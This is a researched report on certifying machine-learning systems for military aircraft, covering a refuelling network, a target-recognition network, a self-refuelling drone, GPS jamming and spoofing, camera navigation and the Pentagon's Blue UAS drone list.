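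That last rule doesn't stop a team from putting nearly identical images in both the training set and the test set. Some of the images come from videos of flight tests, where two frames a fraction of a second apart are different images but look almost the same. Assigning each whole flight to one set or the other would be safer.

The lighting quota is also weak because the sample requirements sort images by average brightness, which can separate a dark scene from a bright one but not a cloudy morning from an equally cloudy afternoon. If the direction of sunlight matters, the team should record the sun's position instead.

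To score the network, the study compares each predicted box with the correct one:

overlap score = area that both boxes cover ÷ total area that either box covers

If both boxes are 100 pixels square and the predicted one is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 square pixels and cover 12,000 in total, so the score is about 0.67. The refuelling requirement averages performance over ten pass marks from 0.5 to 0.95, and this box would pass only four. It would also pass the single mark of 0.5 used for target recognition. The stricter test suits refuelling because guiding the boom requires an accurate position, whereas an analyst looking for tanks mainly needs to know roughly where they are.

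Both requirements average over many images, so a network can score well and still fail for many frames in a row. Missing the receiver in one frame out of every 20 may be harmless if the system can fill the gaps. A network that misses it in every frame for three seconds whenever the sun is behind the receiver could have the same average but be much more dangerous. A safety assessment needs to cover how errors cluster in time as well as how many there are.

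### The target recognition network: level E

The other hypothetical network has to find and classify vehicles, infrastructure and weapon systems, including tanks, airfields and missile launchers, in infrared images from a surveillance drone. It shows the results to a human operator, who makes the decisions. Because a wrong label does not affect the flight, the safety assessment assigns the network level E, the lowest grade.

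Its data requirements are more complicated than those for refuelling.

| Condition | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Each of the seven possible combinations of vehicles, infrastructure and weapon systems | 12% |
| No targets | 16% |
| Day, night and the transition between them | one third each |
| Snow, forest, sea, mountains or rocks, and urban areas | 20% each |
| Decoys in the training set and most checking sets | 10% |
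| Decoys in the robustness test set | 40% |

In the example, the system requirements require the network to work in deserts, but the detailed list of environments includes snow and omits deserts. A team could therefore fill every quota and deliver a network trained without any desert data. The process relies on reviewers to notice such gaps when they check that the detailed requirements comply with the broader ones.

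The quotas also control each condition separately and not the combinations. A data set could meet the targets for night images and forest images without containing a single forest at night. Even with an even spread, the numbers shrink quickly. In a test set of 6,000 images, the number showing only vehicles, in a forest, at night, would be

6,000 × 1/3 × 1/5 × 0.12 = 48.

About five of those would contain decoys. Even if the network handled all five correctly, its true error rate in those conditions could be as high as 45 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. An army that expects to search forests at night for hidden vehicles would need far more images of that situation.

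### Decoys and adversarial inputs

A decoy, such as an inflatable tank, imitates a real target. Decoys are one kind of adversarial input, meaning an input designed to make a network fail. Another example is a pattern painted on a truck so that the network no longer recognises it. De Cacqueray and colleagues also mention infrared jammers, which interfere with the image itself.

The study also uses the phrase "adversarial examples" for clouds and the boom in the refuelling case. Tests with clouds may look similar to tests with decoys, but a good result with clouds should still be valid next year because clouds do not adapt to the network. A good result with decoys may not be, since the people who build them can study the network's mistakes and improve their designs.

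The robustness test set contains so many decoys because a network could give the right answer on, say, 95 per cent of ordinary images but only 20 per cent of images with decoys.

| Share of images with decoys | Overall share of right answers |
|---|---|
| 10%, as in most of the data sets | 87.5% |
| 40%, as in the robustness test set | 65% |
| 80%, against an enemy with many decoys | 35% |

With 10 per cent decoys, the overall result looks respectable and mostly hides the system's weakness against them. The robustness test set, with 40 per cent decoys, makes the weakness obvious, but that share is not a forecast of what an enemy will do. Separate results for decoys and ordinary targets, like those for encounter types in the ACAS Xu simulations, would let the military user weight them by the share of decoys it expects. The separate results will still be misleading if the enemy introduces a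 type of decoy that was not in the test.

The draft standard can cover decoys because a team can treat them as a robustness requirement. Its first issue excludes information security, however, so it does not cover an enemy tampering with the training images. The Airbus study also leaves this problem out. If somebody added photographs of missile launchers labelled as civilian lorries, the network could learn to ignore real launchers and still pass a test drawn from the same corrupted collection.

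### Secrecy and a domain that keeps changing

De Cacqueray and colleagues conclude that the W-shaped process works for both systems, but that military use makes it harder to define the operational design domain on which the process depends. The customer may be unable to tell the manufacturer where the aircraft will fly, which aircraft it will refuel or which targets it will look for. If the domain is incomplete as a result, the manufacturer can carry out every later step correctly and still produce a network for the wrong conditions. Secrecy can also prevent the manufacturer from obtaining real images.

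One proposed remedy is to involve the customer in training. This would work well if the air force trained the network on its own secure computers, using a method and a basic network from the manufacturer. The air force would know the true domain and could use its classified images. But it would also become partly responsible for the evidence, and would need people who can manage data to the required standard. The manufacturer could not fully explain a later failure without access to those images. If the manufacturer wanted to sell the same network to civil customers, a civil authority could not examine the complete record either.

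A manufacturer could limit this problem by keeping two versions of the data. The civil version would contain only unclassified images and have its own complete set of test results. The air force would then add its own images and repeat the training and tests. The civil authority could accept the network trained on the civil version, and the military authority could use the evidence for that network as a starting point. The retrained network would still be a different product.

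The study also recommends synthetic images, which a computer generates from three-dimensional models. They can show an F-16 at any angle, or a missile launcher that nobody has photographed. The data requirements allow real and synthetic images in every set. The refuelling example uses the same generator for training images and for testing the network in simulated scenarios. If the generator makes every aircraft slightly too shiny, the network may learn to rely on the shine, and the simulated tests will not reveal the mistake.

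The best way to check the generator is to compare the network's scores on real and synthetic images of the same conditions. If the network scores 94 per cent on real sunny mornings and 95 per cent on synthetic ones, the team can place some trust in the generator for sunny mornings. If the scores differ by 20 points, the team should not use the generator to fill gaps elsewhere. This comparison is harder for enemy equipment, where synthetic images are used because real ones are scarce. Infrared images add another difficulty, because the generator must predict how warm an engine or a decoy will be as well as what it looks like.

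Neither remedy can cover conditions that the customer has left out of the domain and does not expect. For those, the network needs to recognise unfamiliar images and warn the operator. The Airbus study helps by testing whether the network's confidence scores reflect its real uncertainty. A convincing decoy is still a problem because it is meant to look familiar.

To defend against enemy attacks, de Cacqueray and colleagues suggest adversarial training, in which the developer includes deliberately misleading images in the training set, followed by verification with similar attacks. This should make known tricks less effective. The results will go out of date, as all security evidence does. A separate team should design the attacks for the final test, because developers tend to test against ideas they already used in training.

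### When updates take longer than the enemy

The remaining proposal is to update the network continually. Changing a network on the ground normally means repeating at least part of the certification or qualification. De Cacqueray and colleagues warn that military updates may be more frequent than the civil updates for which the draft standard was written.

Suppose an enemy introduces a new decoy every six weeks. The army needs two weeks to collect images and retrain the network, and another 12 weeks to get the new version approved. The update reaches the drones after 14 weeks, by which time the enemy has replaced that decoy twice. If approval took one week, the update would arrive after three weeks and be useful for the next three.

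The level E grade makes such a short approval realistic. If the target recognition software is strictly separate from the software that flies the drone, as on Protector, an update should not reopen the airworthiness case, and the army mainly has to repeat the mission tests. It could automate many of them by running each new version on a fixed set of old targets and decoys, plus a fresh set from the past few weeks. The old set is needed because training a network on one kind of target can make it worse at recognising another.

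The refuelling network has a higher safety grade and needs a slower approval, but its operating conditions also change more slowly. F-15s look much the same from year to year. A new receiver type would require new images and new tests, but the air force would usually know about it well in advance. The need for fast updates therefore conflicts most with careful certification when a function affects flight safety and also has to respond to an enemy, such as a network that steers a drone away from missiles.

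De Cacqueray and colleagues mention learning during operations as a further possibility, which the draft standard sensibly does not cover. A network that changes in flight is no longer the one that the team tested, and an enemy could train it to make mistakes by repeatedly showing it the same decoy.

Updates depend on noticing when the network has begun to fail. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect declining performance and changes in the data after a system enters service. A civil operator can often compare a prediction with what happened later. In war, a drone may photograph a supposed missile launcher and return without anyone learning whether the launcher was real. An army would have to confirm a sample of the network's results by other means, such as closer photographs. Otherwise, it may not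 realise for months that the network is misclassifying a new decoy.

### The lowest safety grade and the military reviews

Target recognition ranks below refuelling on the airworthiness scale, although a mistake could contribute to an attack on the wrong people. The ranking is correct because the scale measures harm from the way an aircraft flies, and mislabelling a bus as a missile launcher does not affect how a drone flies. The draft standard matches the amount of work to the effect on flight safety, so a level E rating alone gives a developer little reason to apply the standard to target recognition. De Cacqueray and colleagues still recommend the full process for the sake of the mission.

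Human review reduces the danger but does not remove it. In an area with 20 real tanks and 80 decoys, the earlier network would find 19 of the tanks and mistake 64 of the decoys for tanks. The operator would see 83 boxes, fewer than a quarter of them correct. An operator who trained with few decoys could easily trust the boxes too much. The relevant tests would therefore include the operator, the display and the time available for a decision, because the network's score does not measure them.

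Military policies on AI and weapons cover some of this. The main one in the United States is Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems* (Costello and Adams, 2023) summarises a 2017 edition of the directive, which called for rigorous testing of hardware and software in the laboratory, on the ground and in flight, and for evidence that the system works as expected in realistic conditions. After any change, developers had to run regression tests, which check that functions that worked before still work.

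The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. It still requires realistic testing, and weapons are expected to work against opponents who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. A test set with ten per cent decoys could show this only if the decoys resembled what a capable enemy would build.

How much of the 2023 directive applies depends on the system the network is connected to. The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft, so it would not apply to the surveillance drone in the Airbus study. If an air force used the network to suggest targets for an armed drone, its testing requirements would apply. If the weapon could also select and attack targets without further action by an operator, senior officials would normally have to approve it before development and again before it entered service. The same network could be used in all three cases and remain at level E.

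Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence policy published in November 2024, covers AI across defence, not only in weapons. It directs project teams to apply the ministry's ethical principles for AI. One of these, reliability, requires teams to define acceptable limits of performance and keep testing against them, particularly when a system changes or moves to a new context. For the target recognition network, a move from snow to desert should count as a new context even if the software is unchanged.

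These policies complement learning assurance by specifying what a military user must be confident about, while the W-shaped process offers a way to organise the evidence. The civil process has no separate grade for harm caused by an aircraft that is flying correctly, so a military authority has to add one. De Cacqueray and colleagues expect that future military standards may have to cover mission importance, robustness in combat and ethics when an authority builds a certification basis from the EMACC handbook. Capdevila Llompart proposed a new NATO standard for military machine learning in an earlier study of visual guidance for refuelling.

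### A drone that refuels itself

A two-day US Navy summit in June 2021 dealt with a much more dangerous refuelling task. Specialists from the American armed services, the FAA, NASA, industry and universities discussed how to certify an unmanned aircraft that refuels from a tanker without human supervision. The tanker trails a hose ending in a basket-shaped funnel called a drogue, and the drone must fly its refuelling probe into the drogue.

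Unmanned aircraft had already shown that they could refuel in flight with little human help, in a NASA and DARPA study in 2006 and in the X-47B programme in 2015. In both cases the aircraft flew under temporary clearances, which require many precautions and do not allow general use. The aim of the summit was to find a route to a permanent clearance.

| | Airbus study | Navy summit |
|---|---|---|
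| Aircraft with the network | tanker | unmanned receiver |
| What the network finds | the receiver | the drogue |
| Method | rigid boom | hose and drogue |
| Human supervision | refuelling operator | none |
| Main protection | learning assurance at level D | learning assurance and an independent monitor |

The summit kept the network's role as small as possible. Conventional software uses satellite navigation to bring the drone to a point 5 to 20 feet behind the drogue. The network then locates the drogue in camera images, and the flight control software uses that position to steer the probe into it. After contact, conventional software takes over again and pushes the drogue about 10 feet forward so that fuel can flow.

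Throughout the procedure, a conventional monitor keeps the drone out of a zone around the tanker. The drone may act autonomously only inside a "corridor of autonomy", a volume behind the tanker with some room for the drogue to move. This is run-time assurance with a very small operating area. The corridor also keeps the operational design domain small, because the network needs to recognise only one object from a few feet away, although the network still has to cope with glare, darkness and rain on the lens.

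The monitor can prevent a collision with the tanker without checking whether the network has located the drogue correctly. If the network reports a position two feet too far to the left, the drone stays inside the corridor and the monitor does not intervene, but the probe misses the drogue or strikes its rim. One miss is usually harmless because the drone can back away and try again, but repeated misses over an ocean with little fuel left could lead to the loss of the aircraft. Learning assurance is still needed to address this risk, and Costello and Adams recommend adapting EASA's W-shaped process for it.

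It is therefore an early case of a military community planning to borrow the civil process, four years before the Airbus study. The two groups' conclusions are compatible. Airbus found that the process fits a function whose failure has minor effects, while the summit found that the process should be combined with a monitor that engineers can verify by conventional means when a failure could destroy two aircraft.

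A civil authority might not accept the resulting evidence, though. Costello and Adams point out that an American military authority can formally accept the remaining risk when software has not met every development requirement, whereas a civil applicant must show compliance or go without a certificate. A drone could refuel safely for years under such a decision and still lack the records a civil regulator would want. Before claiming credit for a military approval, an applicant needs to check whether the authority found that the network met the requirements or accepted the risk that remained because it did not.

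The summit's design also depends heavily on satellite navigation, which guides the drone to the tanker, keeps it in position during refuelling and gives the monitor both aircraft's positions. Like Auto GCAS, it is therefore vulnerable to falsified signals.

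## Jammed and falsified satellite signals: one threat, two security processes

Auto GCAS and the Navy's self-refuelling drone both depend on satellite navigation, which an opponent can disrupt from the ground, a ship or another aircraft. Civil aircraft face the same interference, often from the same transmitters, but civil and military authorities ask for different evidence that an aircraft can cope with it.

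### How jamming and spoofing work

A satellite navigation receiver measures how long signals from several satellites take to arrive and calculates its position from the delays. An error of a millionth of a second in one delay changes the measured distance to that satellite by about 300 metres. The system is vulnerable because the signals are extremely weak by the time they reach an aircraft and, according to EASA, because there is no way to authenticate them.

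Jamming drowns out satellite signals with noise, so the receiver stops producing a position and the crew usually notice at once. Spoofing replaces the signals with counterfeits, so the receiver calculates a false position, sometimes without any warning in the cockpit.

In June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, Todd Humphreys and a group of students used spoofing to take over a drone at White Sands, New Mexico. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012), they repeatedly overrode the hovering drone's navigation signals from about a kilometre away. Iran had claimed to have brought down an American military drone the same way in late 2011, but had not proved it. The Texas demonstration showed that such an attack was technically feasible, but gave much less information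 about how hard it would be against a fast-moving drone with other sensors to check its position.

### Interference with civil flights

Airliners lost the GPS signal about twice as often in 2025 as in 2021. The rate rose from 28.1 to a provisional 57.1 losses per 1,000 flights, according to aircraft-recorded data in *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) by IATA, the airlines' trade association. IATA considers armed forces the largest source of deliberate, serious interference with civil flights.

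Pilots' reports would give a much lower count. Workshop slides from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 2026) put the pilot reporting ratio at 2.6 to 8.1 per cent. EASA also lets airlines choose not to report jamming that had no effect on safety, though it wants every case of spoofing reported. AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks* cites IATA data showing a 193 per cent rise in spoofing reports since 2023. Part of that rise may therefore reflect changes in reporting.

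The effects can outlast the interference. Of 397 transatlantic flights spoofed over the Black Sea, about 10 per cent were still broadcasting the lowest grade of position quality when they reached oceanic airspace, according to the ICAO slides. A false position can also trigger a "pull up" warning over flat ground or prevent a genuine one near a mountain, and the aircraft may broadcast the wrong position to others nearby.

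So far, crews and controllers have usually found a way around the problem. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) describes a Finnair flight that had to break off its approach to Kuopio because of interference, but landed on time after changing runway and approach direction. A drone would need its own software or a remote pilot to do the same. Alternatives to satellite navigation may also become scarcer. EU rules restrict most conventional navigation procedures from June 2030 in favour of ones that largely use satellites, although EASA has concluded that these rules need amending.

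### Why past failures do not predict attacks

In November 2026, jamming affected 140 aircraft between Denmark and Britain. Martinsen (2026) reports in *140 fly ramt af jamming* that a Russian warship was at the centre of the affected area, and quotes an observer who had never seen anything similar so far west. Earlier that month, a disruption affected dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*). Katola cites an analyst who also suspects a ship, with its tracker switched off, of causing the interference over Stockholm.

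Suppose a company had flown drones across that part of the North Sea 30,000 times without losing the satellite signal. By the rule of three, it could be 95 per cent confident that it would lose the signal on fewer than one flight in 10,000. If a ship with a jammer then arrived, every drone within range would lose the signal. The estimate would no longer hold, even though the company had counted correctly and its receivers had not changed, because the rule assumes that future flights will resemble past ones.

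Attacks also affect many aircraft at once. If 20 drones each lose the signal independently on 5 per cent of flights, the chance that all 20 lose it together is

0.05²⁰ ≈ 10⁻²⁶.

With a jammer in range of all 20 drones, it is close to 1. The first number would badly mislead an air force that sends 20 drones so that some will get through.

An attacker can also respond to the safety case. If an authority allows a drone to rely on satellites alone because interference is rare on its route, the drone becomes a more attractive target there. A designer can avoid this problem by assuming an attack will happen and showing that the aircraft remains safe. Recorded interference rates are still useful for choosing routes, and they show that losing the signal is now common for civil aircraft.

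### The civil security process

EASA accepts a process that uses the difficulty of an attack in place of a failure rate. Its *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) refers applicants to three standards that EUROCAE and RTCA published jointly. The first, ED-202A, which RTCA calls DO-326A, sets out the process. The second contains detailed methods, and the third covers protection after the aircraft enters service. In October 2024, EUROCAE replaced ED-202A with ED-202B, *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), which improves the guidance on assessing changes.

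The table applies the process to an invented cargo drone that flies over towns and navigates by satellite.

| Step | Spoofing of the cargo drone |
|---|---|
| Describe the security environment | anyone near the route could operate a transmitter |
| Identify the assets | receiver, navigation computer, autopilot |
| Identify the attack paths | false signals enter through the antenna and reach the autopilot as a position |
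| Assess the effect on safety | the drone leaves its route unnoticed and may crash into a building: catastrophic |
| Assess the existing protection | the receiver rejects sudden jumps in position |
| Decide whether the risk is acceptable | no, because an attacker could shift the position slowly |
| Add a measure and check that it works | compare the satellite position with one from a camera |

The team repeats the last two steps until the remaining risks are acceptable. If the drone leaves its route unnoticed, that is a threat condition, the security equivalent of a failure condition in a safety assessment. How difficult the attack is depends partly on the equipment, knowledge and access an attacker needs.

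Some invented numbers show what evidence the new measure needs. Suppose the drone raises an alarm when the two positions differ by 60 metres, and an attacker shifts the satellite position by half a metre per second. The alarm then sounds after

60 ÷ 0.5 = 120 seconds.

By then, the drone may be 60 metres off its route, plus any error in the camera's position. A test with sudden jumps would not reveal this. EASA expects a combination of analysis, inspections, reviews and robustness tests and, where necessary, further tests from an attacker's point of view. According to the trade publication Military Embedded Systems, the evidence for the authority includes the verification results and the security assurance levels assigned to the protective measures.

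Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on the type of aircraft. Under EASA's guidance, a threat with a major effect on safety could be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a large helicopter. A military authority that wants to reuse a civil assessment therefore needs to know which risks the civil authority accepted, and for which type of aircraft.

Jamming fits this process less well than spoofing. The scope of the methods standard, reproduced by GlobalSpec, includes forged data but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic disturbance. On a plain reading, this makes spoofing the security team's responsibility and leaves jamming to the safety team. According to the same text, safety processes had not previously had to consider intentional disruption, so the safety team might treat jamming as a random loss of signal and give it a failure rate. In its safety bulletin on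 satellite interference, revised in July 2026, EASA recommends that manufacturers assess the cumulative effects of jamming and spoofing on their products. If manufacturers do so, that should help to close the gap.

### Protecting the organisations behind the aircraft

An attacker who cannot reach the drone might instead break into the company that prepares its maps. According to GlobalSpec, ED-202 covers outside matters only as far as they affect the security of the aircraft's design. The EU's separate rules for organisations, known as Part-IS, have applied to approved design and production organisations since October 2025, and to most airlines, larger maintenance companies and air traffic service providers since February 2026.

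Each organisation must run an information security management system to identify risks that could affect aviation safety, protect against them, detect incidents and recover from them. It must notify its authority of serious incidents as soon as it knows of them and normally send a fuller report within 72 hours.

The Part-IS rules could be valuable for learned functions, because the first issue of the learning assurance standard leaves out information security. A company that limits who can change its training images, and records who does, is better protected against someone who adds false labels, and it could offer the same records to a military customer. But the rules address only dangers to aviation safety, so they might not cover the theft of a map if the thief changed nothing. An air force would care a great deal about that theft, because the map could reveal where it plans to fly.

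### What military security adds

A military assessment usually starts with particular opponents. Intelligence services estimate which jammers those opponents have, how powerful the jammers are and where the opponents are likely to use them. In the United States, large programmes work from a threat report that the intelligence community validates and updates throughout the system's life. The resulting assessment is more specific than the civil assumption that somebody near the route may have a transmitter, but it is usually classified, so the manufacturer may receive only a required level of resistance without the reasons for it.

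The military process also protects the mission and the aircraft's equipment and data. If a jammed cargo drone lands safely at the nearest site, the civil design has worked. But if a reconnaissance drone turns back every time it is jammed, an opponent can stop its missions by jamming alone. If it lands in hostile territory, the opponent may get the aircraft, its maps and its encryption keys. An armed force may therefore want the drone to erase its keys after a long loss of contact. The safety team then has to show that the drone won't erase them by mistake while it is over a town and still needs them to navigate.

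Armed forces can also use encrypted signals, such as GPS's military codes and the service that Europe's Galileo system provides for authorised government users. An attacker without the keys cannot forge these signals, but can still jam them or record and rebroadcast them. Some military antennas reduce reception from the jammer's direction, which helps when the noise comes from only a few places. Civil users have had weaker protection since July 2025, when Galileo began a free service that authenticates its navigation messages but doesn't prevent jamming or every kind of replay. Test results from a military drone with an encrypted receiver therefore provide little support for an otherwise identical civil version with an ordinary receiver.

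Tests under electronic attack need special permission because the interference would affect everyone else in range. Armed forces run them at remote ranges, with transmitters that imitate an opponent's equipment, and often classify the results. Norway's annual Jammertest, on the island of Andøya, lets civil companies test against real jamming and spoofing. Public agencies, including the defence research establishment, supervise the event. A drone manufacturer could test the same aircraft at a military range and at Jammertest, and show the Jammertest results to any authority.

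A separate security authority may then have to approve the system. In the United States, an official outside the airworthiness chain decides whether to accept the remaining security risk and grant an authorisation to operate. The type's airworthiness approval cannot replace this authorisation. The US Navy requires both an airworthiness and a cyber security assessment for flight clearance. Britain moved away from separate accreditation in 2023 and made the people responsible for each programme answerable for its security throughout its life.

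### One military authority's view of civil assessments

The military process can still build on ED-202A. A technical document from the Italian Ministry of Defence (2020) places the civil process alongside the traditional analysis of component failures and adds threats to that analysis. *Cyber Security*, written by Australia's DASA around 2021 for crewed aircraft, goes further by recommending ED-202A as the way to show compliance. It also explains which assessments from other authorities an applicant may reuse.

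| Earlier approval | Can an applicant rely on its security assessment? |
|---|---|
| EASA | yes, after a review |
| UK Military Aviation Authority | yes, after a review |
| FAA | no, but it can inform a new assessment |
| US Navy, Air Force and Army | no, but it can inform a new assessment |

The review covers differences in the aircraft's configuration, role and environment. The applicant also has to reconsider every risk that the earlier authority accepted, because Australian work safety law requires people to eliminate or minimise risks as far as is reasonably practicable, even if those risks are already at a permitted level.

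DASA would rather reuse a civil assessment from EASA than one from an allied air force, because it based its own requirements on EASA's and can tell what EASA's assessment covers. It had tried and failed to find out how the US Air Force and Army protected their aircraft, and had too little information to confirm that the US Navy's process was equivalent. The American assessments may have been more thorough, but DASA couldn't give them credit without knowing enough about how they were done.

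### A camera in place of satellites

One way to cope with both jamming and spoofing is to navigate by looking at the ground. Pilots did this for decades before GPS, and the Swiss company Daedalean set out to do the same with a camera and software, as it explains in *GPS Denied*. A downward-facing camera photographs the terrain, and a neural network helps match features such as roads and field boundaries to a stored map. A related method, visual odometry, estimates how far the aircraft has moved between successive images. It needs no map, but its errors accumulate. If the drift is 1 per cent of the distance flown, the estimated position is 200 metres out after 20 kilometres.

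Aerospace Innovations' *The Solution to GPS-Denied Navigation* gives the map-based method's accuracy as about 20 metres horizontally and 15 metres vertically. Maps made from other companies' data work well only above about 200 metres. That rules them out for small civil drones that must stay below 120 metres, and would also rule them out for a military drone that flies low to avoid radar.

Inside GNSS's *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications* lists four navigation requirements for a civil aircraft on approach: accuracy, availability, continuity and integrity. Availability means the service works when the flight needs it, and continuity means it does not stop partway through. Integrity means the system warns the user in time when its position is too inaccurate to trust.

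A system can be accurate but have poor integrity. Take a drone that must stay within 100 metres of its route, with a camera position that is usually within 20 metres. Suppose the network matches one image in 10,000 to the wrong village. The average error hardly changes, but at one image per second the drone gets a wildly wrong position 0.36 times per hour. If a monitor catches all but one in 1,000 of these, the rate of undetected errors is

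0.36 × 10⁻³ = 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour,

far too high for a function whose failure could cause a crash over a town. The drone therefore has to combine the camera with other sensors.

*Final Presentation available for NAVISP EL1-087 bis* (2026), from a European Space Agency project, describes a "safety cage" that supervises a satellite receiver and a learned visual odometry system and adjusts how much each contributes to the position estimate. It handles poor light, frozen images, camera failures and degraded satellite signals, and combining the two sources improved accuracy and robustness. These results support its use against faults and bad weather, but an opponent who deliberately causes several of these problems at once is a harder test.

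### What the camera evidence proves in war

Suppose a manufacturer has tested the camera system thoroughly for civil cargo flights and now offers it to an air force.

| Civil evidence | Use in the military assessment |
|---|---|
| Camera calibration, timing and resistance to vibration | reusable with the same equipment and similar flying |
| Records of conventional software development | reusable up to the same assurance level |
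| Position errors, listed by height, terrain and light | reusable for conditions that match |
| One average position error for all flights | of little use |
| Rate of undetected false matches | needs measuring again over the new terrain |
| Tests with fog, snow and a dirty lens | a starting point, with smoke and dazzling light still to test |

War can change the terrain faster than anyone updates the map. After the Kakhovka dam in Ukraine broke in June 2023, a reservoir of about 2,000 square kilometres drained, and dense young vegetation later covered much of its bed. A camera system with an older map would try to match a shoreline that no longer exists. Harvests, snow and new buildings also change civil terrain, but war damage is concentrated where military drones fly. An opponent might also build false landmarks, like the decoys used against target recognition.

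The effect on integrity can be much larger than the effect on accuracy. In the example above, suppose damaged terrain makes false matches 50 times as common and makes the monitor ten times as likely to miss them. Undetected errors are then 500 times as frequent, at 0.18 per hour. A stricter monitor could reject more of the unfamiliar images, but the drone would then spend longer without a position. A civil drone could divert to a landing site, but a military drone may have nowhere to divert to. Civil and military users might therefore choose different monitor settings and need to test each separately.

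Light is the other condition an opponent can exploit. Suppose fog or darkness blinds the camera on 1 per cent of flights, and a drone loses the satellite signal on 5 per cent. If the two are independent, it loses both on

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of flights,

or one in 2,000. An opponent who waits for fog before switching on the jammer can raise this to one flight in 100, and would need to jam far less often than before. With a smoke generator, the opponent doesn't have to wait. The civil tests of the camera in fog remain correct, but the military authority cannot multiply the two rates.

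Combat flights under jamming give a civil authority weak evidence of how accurately a drone navigates by camera. Engineers measure the error in a camera-derived position by comparing it with a trusted position, usually from satellites, and a jammed combat flight has no such reference. The air force may know that the drone reached its destination, but not whether its estimated position was off by 20 or 200 metres along the way. A civil authority would learn more from a range test with jammed navigation signals and an independent tracking system on the ground.

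### Daedalean and Destinus

Daedalean has done more than most companies to develop civil learning assurance. EASA and Daedalean followed their 2020 report with *CoDANN II*, which covers run-time monitoring, the assurance level of a neural network and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Detecting unfamiliar inputs matters for damaged terrain. Daedalean also worked with the FAA on a learned system for landing guidance, to check whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the intent of American certification rules. According to Future Transport-News' *Daedalean concludes joint FAA project on neural network based runway landing guidance*, the system detected a runway absent from its training data from almost 5 kilometres away. This result is encouraging, but one runway is little evidence of how often the system would succeed elsewhere.

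The product closest to approval was a camera system with a different purpose, detecting other aircraft. AIN's *Situational Intelligence* (2025) reported that Daedalean was working with EASA and the FAA to certify one version for aeroplanes and another for helicopters, both to level C. The company had completed two of the four audits and expected certification by the end of 2025.

In August 2025, the drone maker Destinus (2025) announced that it would buy Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs (about $225 million) and described the company's software as "certifiable". When Destinus (2026) completed the purchase in January 2026, it called the technology "certified". As of December 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have announced a certificate for it, so "certifiable" is the safer description.

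Destinus says Daedalean's team will continue its civil work. The military uses Destinus lists include navigation without satellites, guidance for interceptors and cruise missiles, and coordination of drone swarms. Daedalean's former chief executive now oversees military programmes. The technology could also go into three of Destinus's drones, Ruta, Hornet and Lord, according to Alcock in *Drone Developer Destinus Acquires AI Pioneer Daedalean*.

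The announcements show that people and technology were meant to move into military products. They do not mention test results, training records or audit findings that a military authority would accept, and Destinus has not published a plan for reusing them. The purchase may well speed up military development, as Destinus claims, even without such reuse, because experienced engineers and working software save time on their own.

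Owning Daedalean spares Destinus an obstacle that Germany faced with Euro Hawk, when it could not get the documents it needed. Destinus now controls Daedalean's records and can show them to an authority, subject to export rules and any agreements with partners. The records still have to match the new function. Level C evidence for detecting aircraft against the sky would not show that an aircraft can find its position by camera over a burnt forest. It would not fully cover an interceptor's seeker either, because the seeker must both detect an aircraft and keep tracking it as it tries to escape.

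If engineers retrain the navigation network on classified images from a war zone, Destinus will need to keep a separate civil version, as with the refuelling network. Customers in both markets would then have to ask which version they are buying. Under its supply-chain rules, an armed force would also ask where the camera and processor came from.

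## The Pentagon's approved drone list: security rules for commercial drones

The US armed forces normally may not buy a drone with a Chinese camera, however safely it flies. Suppose two survey drone models have the same frame, motors and batteries, and each crashes about once in 1,000 hours, but one has an American camera and radio and the other has Chinese ones. SORA, the civil risk method for small drones, would treat them alike, but the Pentagon could buy only the model with the American parts.

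The Pentagon keeps the Blue UAS (uncrewed aircraft systems) list to help military buyers find commercial drones that have passed its checks on origin and cyber security. Since January 2026, drones on the list have also been exempt from federal restrictions on foreign-made models, so the list now affects what farmers and police forces can buy.

### Which parts and countries the law bars

The list exists because of section 848 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2020, the annual law that sets American defence policy. As Host (2019) reported, the section bars the Pentagon from buying or operating drones made in China or by a company based there. The ban also covers drones with certain Chinese parts or operating software, and drones that use network connections or data storage located in China or provided by a Chinese company.

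The ban does not cover some parts. DroneXL's *Blue UAS Cleared List* (2026) points out that listed drones can contain Chinese motors, batteries and speed controllers (the electronics that set how fast each motor turns). The table compares the ban with the two kinds of risk.

| Part | Could a fault bring the drone down? | Could it leak data or let an intruder in? | Barred if Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
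| Flight controller | yes | yes | yes |
| Radio | yes, without a safe fallback | yes | yes |
| Camera and its stabilising mount | rarely | yes | yes |
| Ground control station | possibly | yes | yes |
| Motor | yes | no | no |
| Battery | yes | unlikely | no |
| Speed controller | yes | unlikely | no |

The ban addresses the risk of spying and sabotage much more than the risk of a crash. A safety assessor would worry about the motors and batteries, but someone checking compliance with section 848 can ignore them. The civil security process in ED-202A would not be a substitute, because it starts from effects on flight safety, and a camera that secretly sent pictures abroad would count for little.

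The law's ban on Chinese drones has exceptions, according to the text reproduced by Wifcon, a website on government contracting. The Pentagon may use them to practise defending against drones, and for intelligence and electronic warfare. The defence secretary can also waive the ban in individual cases by certifying to Congress in writing that the national interest requires it.

China was at first the only barred country. Congress added Russia, Iran and North Korea in 2022, according to the retailer Blue Skies Drone Shop. Since October 2024, contractors have also been unable to use drones from DJI, the Chinese market leader, in their work for the Pentagon.

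### How the list works

Congress did not assign any agency to certify compliance, so a manufacturer's claim that its drone is "compliant" may not have been independently checked. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, launched Blue UAS in 2020 to check such claims. The first list had five drones. DIU (2025) counted more than 39 drones and 165 components on 19 November 2025, and DroneXL reports more than 50 drones by early 2026.

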